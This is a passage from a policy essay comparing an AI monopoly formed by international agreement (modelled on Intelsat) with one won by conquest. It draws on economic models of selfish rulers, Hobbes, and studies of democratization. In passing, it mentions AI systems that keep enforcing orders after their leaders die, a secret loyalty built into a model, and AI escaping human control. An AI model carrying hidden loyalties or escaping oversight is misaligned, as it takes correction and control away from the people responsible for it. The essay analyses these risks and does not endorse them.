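The original Intelsat was a monopoly by agreement, or close to one, and its strongest member gave up power. Hadshar describes how the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964 to run a global satellite system. The United States was far ahead in the technology and could have built the system alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and imposing a system on others would have been less impressive.

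Under the interim agreement, the United States had 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed the support of members with another 12.5%, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, which meant the Europeans couldn't block those decisions forever. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

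In return for these favourable terms, the United States promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later. Talks began in 1969, and the new agreement took effect in 1973. It capped the American vote share at 40% and took management of the system away from COMSAT, a company the United States government had created. It also let members set up separate satellite systems under certain conditions.

Everyone had expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could wait for a better deal. With AGI, the leader's advantage might grow instead. Hadshar acknowledges that the United States might then be less willing to trade later influence for early control. Intelsat is therefore weakest as a precedent for the weaker founders of an AI project gaining influence later, which is where they would most need it.

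Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for more than a decade. It then faced competition from domestic systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Competition forced it to cut its prices, and the United States had less reason to support it after the Cold War ended. It was privatized in 2001, 37 years after the interim agreement.

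Intelsat's dominance ended without a war. But Intelsat never had the power to stop outsiders, and the Soviet Union launched a rival system in 1971, though that system stayed small. Members could also build their own satellites without threatening anyone's survival. An AI monopoly would have to stop its members from gradually breaking away like this, so it couldn't fade as Intelsat did unless they first decided that competition was safe.

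### Enforcement by machines

True monopolies of power are too rare for history to show how long one would last. Even a government that won a civil war completely had foreign neighbours who could shelter its enemies or invade. The German monarchy fell in 1918 and the Italian one in 1946, both after disastrous wars with other states. A worldwide AI monopoly would face no such foreign threat.

Many of the civil war studies also follow the peace for only five or ten years. Mason notes that peace after a civil war becomes less likely to break down the longer it lasts. An AI treaty could instead become more fragile with time, if each year brought one member closer to a breakthrough.

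The largest difference is that no past ruler could automate enforcement. A winner whose AI systems replaced soldiers and officials could face much less risk of mutiny. The systems might even keep following its leaders' instructions after those leaders died, which would reduce the problem of succession. If so, conquest with advanced AI would be more durable than the record of past conquerors suggests.

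Automated enforcement could also help an agreement. If the founders of a joint project could build an AI that reliably enforced their treaty, it could act as the third party that civil war settlements often lacked. The follower in the worked example could then accept its 40%, because the leader could no longer take it back. All the founders would have to be able to check the AI before it became too powerful to correct, and while the leader was still weak enough to need their consent.

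## How each kind of monopoly would treat those under it

Hobbes thought rulers have a selfish reason to look after their subjects. In chapter 18 of *Leviathan* he considers the complaint that unlimited power leaves people exposed to their ruler's greed. He replies that rulers gain nothing by weakening their subjects, because a ruler's strength and glory depend on his subjects' vigour. In chapter 19 he adds that no king can be rich, glorious or safe if his subjects are poor, or too weak to fight his enemies.

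This reason applies to a conqueror as much as to a chosen ruler, since either would be left with the country they had ruined. If Hobbes is right, the joint project in scenario A and the winner in scenario B would have the same motive to govern well.

The origin of a monopoly could still affect its conduct by influencing whose cooperation the rulers need, what checks limit them, what kind of people end up in charge, and what habits they bring from the struggle.

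### How much a selfish ruler takes

The economist Mancur Olson became interested in this problem through a remark by a villager in southern Italy, who said that monarchy is best because the king owns the country and, like the owner of a house, fixes the wiring when it goes wrong. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) found part of the answer in 1920s China. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed people heavily, but he also suppressed roving bandits, and most people in his territory seem to have preferred him to them. A roving bandit takes what he can and leaves, so people stop producing anything worth stealing. A "stationary bandit" gets more by taking a regular share and leaving people a reason to work. He also gains from keeping the peace, because people then produce more and he gets a share of it.

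Like Hume, Olson thought that governments of large populations normally began by force and not by agreement.

McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, turned the idea into a mathematical model, which McGuire (2001), in *Failures in Governance*, later restated. Let *t* be the tax rate, and let *r* be the fraction of potential output that people still produce at that rate. The ruling group earns a fraction *F* of the income in the market and keeps the taxes, so its total share of output is

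S = F + (1 − F)t.

The group chooses the tax rate that makes *r* × *S* as large as possible. Suppose that output falls steadily as taxes rise, so that *r* = 1 − *t*. A lone ruler who earns nothing in the market receives *t*(1 − *t*), which is largest when the tax rate is one half. For a group that does earn something, the best rate is

t = (1 − 2F) / (2(1 − F)),

or zero if that is negative. The table shows the results when potential output is 100.

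| Ruling group's share of market income | Tax rate | Output | Ruling group's total income | Everyone else's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 10% | 44% | 56 | 28 | 28 |
| 30% | 29% | 71 | 36 | 36 |
| 50% | 0% | 100 | 50 | 50 |

A group with a large stake in the economy takes less because high taxes also shrink its own earnings. Once it earns half of all income, it does best by taking nothing for itself.

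These figures leave out public goods, such as courts and roads, which taxes also have to pay for. In an example of McGuire's that includes them, a society that agreed on everything would tax itself at 25%, spend all the revenue on public goods and have 432 units left to consume. An autocrat would tax the same society at 50%, spend half the revenue on public goods and keep the other half, leaving his subjects 128 units to consume. By the formula above, a ruling group that earned a third of all income would also choose a rate of 25%. It would then need all the revenue for public goods, so it would treat everyone as well as the society that agreed on everything.

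The nine founders of Intelsat for AGI earn a much larger share of the world's income than any company or single country. If they had to tax everyone at the same rate, the model would predict that they would treat people more mildly than a lone winner would. The difference comes from the ruling group's size and income, not from the treaty. A conqueror with an enormous economy would therefore have much of the same incentive to be mild, while a few executives who signed a treaty would not.

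Olson points out that an autocrat who expects to lose power soon will confiscate anything worth more than the taxes it would yield in his remaining time. The winner in scenario B might therefore treat those under it worse if it feared a coup than if it felt secure.

McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, acknowledges that this kind of model treats the government as a single actor with no internal conflicts and assumes that the ruler stays in power indefinitely at no cost. The model also doesn't explain how a group came to rule, so it can't capture how the struggle itself might change the winners' behavior.

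### When machines do the work

In the model, the only restraint on the ruler is that people work less when taxes rise. Suppose that machines did all the work and produced the same amount at any tax rate. The ruling group's share, *F* + (1 − *F*)*t*, would then grow with the tax rate unless the group already earned all the income, so even a group that earned 99% would do best by taking the last 1%.

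The change could come gradually. The next table shows the tax rate each group would choose if a 100% tax stopped all production, halved it or left it unchanged.

| Ruling group's share of market income | A 100% tax stops production | A 100% tax halves production | A 100% tax changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 29% | 79% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

A lone ruler would already take everything in the middle case, when half of production still depended on people's willingness to work.

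The rulers would still want a productive economy. In McGuire's example, if taxes never discouraged anyone, the best spending on public goods would leave 1,024 units to consume, well over twice as much as the society that agreed on everything could consume. But the rulers would get all 1,024. They would pay for power stations and perhaps for courts to settle disputes between companies, but a school would be worth nothing to them if its pupils would never produce anything.

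Hobbes's other reason for expecting decent treatment is that a king needs strong subjects to fight his enemies. The holder of a worldwide AI monopoly would have no strong enemies, and machines could fight the weak ones. Having no strong enemies would also remove an excuse for high taxes, since Hobbes says rulers make their heaviest demands mainly to prepare for war. The remaining motive is glory. A ruler might still want the admiration of flourishing people, but that is a much weaker motive than depending on them for food.

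This problem arises under both kinds of monopoly. The citizens of the founding states in scenario A could vote, but their governments would no longer depend on their work or taxes. A government that stopped holding elections would therefore lose less than one that did so today.

The model assumes that rulers are completely selfish, but few people are. If AI made the world a thousand times richer, a ruler could keep 99% of output and still give everyone else ten times what the whole world produces now. Even slight goodwill might make people rich, though they would still live at the ruler's mercy.

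### One people over another

So far the rulers have had to tax everyone at the same rate. McGuire also considers rulers who can treat groups differently, using the example of a home country that controls a colony. The home government cares about all its own citizens equally and not at all about the colonists. It taxes the colony at the rate that raises the most revenue and spends on the colony's public goods only what it expects to get back in taxes. An autocrat would treat the colony the same way.

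Suppose the home country and the colony each have the same economy as in McGuire's earlier example. If each governed itself well, people in each would consume 432 units. If the home country ruled the colony and spent the proceeds on its own public goods, its citizens would consume about 604 units and the colonists 128. Together they would consume 732 units instead of 864, so the arrangement is wasteful as well as unfair, but the home country's voters would have no selfish reason to end it.

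This removes most of the advantage that the nine founders seemed to have. A coalition that can set separate terms for outsiders has no stake in their income, however large its members' economies are. Perfect democracy among the members wouldn't help outsiders either, since the home country in the example already represents its own people perfectly.

Hobbes saw the same thing in the Roman Empire. In chapter 19 he says that when the Roman people governed Judea through an official, they were a monarch to the Judeans, who had no right to take part in the government. He calls this a monarchy "of one people over another people", rather than a democracy or an aristocracy. An agreed monopoly would look like this to any country that had no vote in it.

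Hobbes admits that foreigners who rule a people often undervalue them, which can lead to oppression. As a remedy, he points to the Romans, who made their government easier to accept by giving Roman citizenship to leading men in conquered nations, and sometimes to whole nations, and by bringing many of them into the Senate. He thought that King James I was attempting something similar when he tried to unite England and Scotland, and that success would probably have prevented the civil wars.

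A conqueror could give its former rivals real power, as Rome did, while a project formed by agreement could refuse new members after its founding. In that case, outsiders might do better under the conqueror. Intelsat for AGI would let other countries buy shares, but poor countries couldn't afford many.

### Restraint inside a coalition

Forethought gives two reasons to expect a coalition of democracies to be less authoritarian than a single democracy. Each member would fear that the others might disempower it, so each would probably demand checks and balances. Few leaders of democracies want to be autocrats, so the median leader of a group is also much less likely to want this than a leader picked at random.

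To see how strong the second reason could be, suppose that each of nine leaders has a 10% chance of wanting to rule as an autocrat, independently of the rest. A project run by one of them has a 1 in 10 chance of being led by a would-be autocrat. If the nine leaders had equal votes, would-be autocrats would need at least five of the nine votes for a majority, and the chance of that is about 1 in 1,100.

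In practice the benefit would be smaller. The United States would have a majority of the votes in Intelsat for AGI, so the median vote on ordinary decisions would always be American and the chance would still be one in ten. Requiring other founders to approve major decisions would help, if nobody found a way around the requirement. The leaders' attitudes to autocracy would also be correlated, because they would hold office in the same years, amid the same crises and political movements. A leader with no interest in autocracy today might also develop one when it became easy.

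In a monopoly by agreement, the members' fear of one another gives each a reason to protect itself, but not to protect anyone outside. Hobbes warns that members of an assembly flatter one another and "serve one another's covetousness and ambition by turns". The Netherlands, for example, might support harsh terms for Brazil in return for American help with the Dutch chip industry. Both the Netherlands and the United States could gain from this deal while keeping every safeguard they had against each other.

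Coalitions may also decide badly. Forethought worries that an international project would be more bureaucratic than a national one and could lose control of its AI through incompetence. Hobbes complains that a large assembly can't take advice in secret, and that it may reverse yesterday's decision because a few members stayed at home. Nine governments would find it harder than one to agree on something terrible, but they would also take longer to stop an AI system that was already harming people.

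The greatest weakness of any check is that the rulers may remove it. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that people in authority might get rid of limits on their power when those limits become inconvenient. The two kinds of monopoly do differ here, because the states in scenario A would design their checks while they could still refuse to join. The winner in scenario B could adopt the same checks, but nobody could have insisted on them, and the winner could probably change them whenever it liked. Scenario A loses this advantage if one member becomes strong enough to ignore the others.

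### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if all AGI development in the West came under one project. China would still have its own, so this would not be an AI monopoly, but many of the effects on ordinary people would be similar.

The main drawback would be a concentration of power. Competing companies have to sell good AI services cheaply to as many people as they can, whereas a single project could keep its best systems for itself. Fewer outside experts would be able to notice wrongdoing, such as someone building a secret loyalty into the AI. The project would also be closer to the government, partly because officials could give it all of their limited time instead of dividing that time among several projects.

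Good design could reduce these problems. For instance, the project might only train and test models, while many private companies adapted them and sold access. Its charter could forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in media companies. But Forethought thinks such rules are less reliable than competition. The project might break its own rules without losing anything, whereas a company that overcharges loses customers to its rivals.

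The expected benefits are less certain than they look:

- **Racing.** Western companies would stop racing one another, but they would also stop scrutinizing one another's systems and trying to look more responsible. If the project pooled its chips and pulled further ahead of China, it could afford to slow down later. But China might respond by centralizing too.
- **Security.** One project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to spend on each, but thieves would have more reason to attack it. If it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects would have had between them.

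Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad. Its best guess is that centralizing would probably be bad overall, because it would concentrate power, but it lists many ways this could be wrong. Governments might be unable to protect several projects from theft, regulation might fail to calm the race between companies, or someone might design a single project with limits that held. The conclusion also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. The researchers put the risk of catastrophe from this at under 10%, and someone who thought it much higher might reasonably prefer a single careful project.

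They are more confident that the difference between good and bad versions of a single project is larger than the difference between having one project and having several. Similarly, good and bad versions of each kind of monopoly seem likely to differ more than monopolies by agreement differ from monopolies by conquest. Centralizing could mean merging every project or shutting down all but the leader, and they give one verdict for both. A merger has one advantage, because the other projects could make market access and outside scrutiny conditions of joining. If those projects had already closed, the leader would face these limits only if it accepted them voluntarily.

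### Power without criticism

Most people want to do good but also want other things, and society pushes them towards doing good by rewarding decent behaviour and punishing bad behaviour. Bad motives are hard to hide from colleagues and neighbours for long, so people often find it easier to become better than to pretend. Companies and countries face similar pressures.

Some writers on AI think that power corrupts mainly by removing these pressures. Nobody can punish a sufficiently powerful ruler, and nobody dares to deliver bad news, so the ruler's picture of the world becomes distorted. Selfish or cruel wishes that social pressure used to keep in check can then grow. The same could happen to an institution, especially since a very powerful one would attract people who want power.

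A monopoly won by conquest seems likely to treat those under it worse than one formed by agreement. A contest that rewards sabotage favours people willing to commit it, and those who win this way may come to believe it was justified. They would also have spent years keeping secrets and treating other developers as enemies, which is poor preparation for governing them. The leaders of a joint project would have had to compromise to set it up, and would still have colleagues whose opinion mattered to them. But this pressure comes from other members, so if all the founders profited from treating Kenya badly, none would have much reason to object.

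States that form a monopoly by agreement might also bring bad habits to it. Those that signed because they expected scenario B could have been racing and spying on one another until the day before they signed.

On an opposing view, truly secure power would make people better. Past rulers were frightened, because losing power often meant death, and badly informed, because everyone around them had reasons to lie. Under Khrushchev, for example, a Soviet regional official promised to triple meat production and briefly did so by slaughtering so many animals that later output collapsed. A ruler with no rivals and an honest superintelligent adviser would have nothing to fear and could find out the truth by asking. Such a ruler could be generous while giving up almost nothing. On this view, a lone conqueror might be better than a coalition whose members still had to fear one another.

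Fear and ignorance did cause many of the horrors of past dictatorships. But the argument relies on the ruler wanting honest advice, and people who get used to flattery often come to prefer it. It also predicts how an average person would change over time, while a struggle for control of AI wouldn't select an average person. Even if most winners improved, a sadistic one could do immense harm, and nobody could remove him. A coalition makes it less likely that everything depends on one person's character, but it also creates more rivalry among the rulers.

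### Democracy after protest, war and invasion

No one has observed an AI monopoly, but political scientists have compared how countries fare after different kinds of struggle. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) compares violent and nonviolent campaigns against governments and occupiers since 1900. Countries were much more likely to be democracies a few years after a successful nonviolent campaign than after a successful violent one. One plausible reason is that a nonviolent campaign needs huge numbers of people, who learn to organize and bargain by taking part. Armed movements rely on secrecy and obedience, and their commanders often go on to run the new government.

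The main difficulty is that people don't choose their methods at random. They may be more likely to protest peacefully in countries that already have strong civic groups or a less brutal government, and such countries might have become democratic anyway. Chenoweth and Stephan accounted for these kinds of differences, but it is hard to measure all of them.

The finding counts against scenario B, since a winner that relied on sabotage would have practiced secrecy and command but not sharing power. It gives only limited support to scenario A, because mass participation may be why the peaceful campaigns led to democracy, and a small group of officials could negotiate a treaty without involving the public.

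*Forced to Be Free?* (Downes and Monten, 2013) examines a closer parallel to conquest, the governments that foreign powers imposed on other countries during the twentieth century. Imposing a new government didn't generally make a country more democratic. Even when the intervening power sponsored elections, it had little success unless the country was already fairly rich, had few deep social divisions and some earlier experience of representative government. West Germany and Japan after 1945 are the famous successes.

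Here too the cases are not a random sample. Foreign powers often intervene in countries already in crisis, and it is hard to find similar countries that they left alone. Downes and Monten tried to correct for this, but there are so few clear successes that it is hard to tell which of the favourable conditions mattered most.

Most of these foreign powers eventually withdrew, or at least had other countries to worry about. A developer that won scenario B would have neither of these reasons to loosen its control. If it did want to restore self-government, the best candidates would probably be countries whose parliaments and courts had survived its victory.
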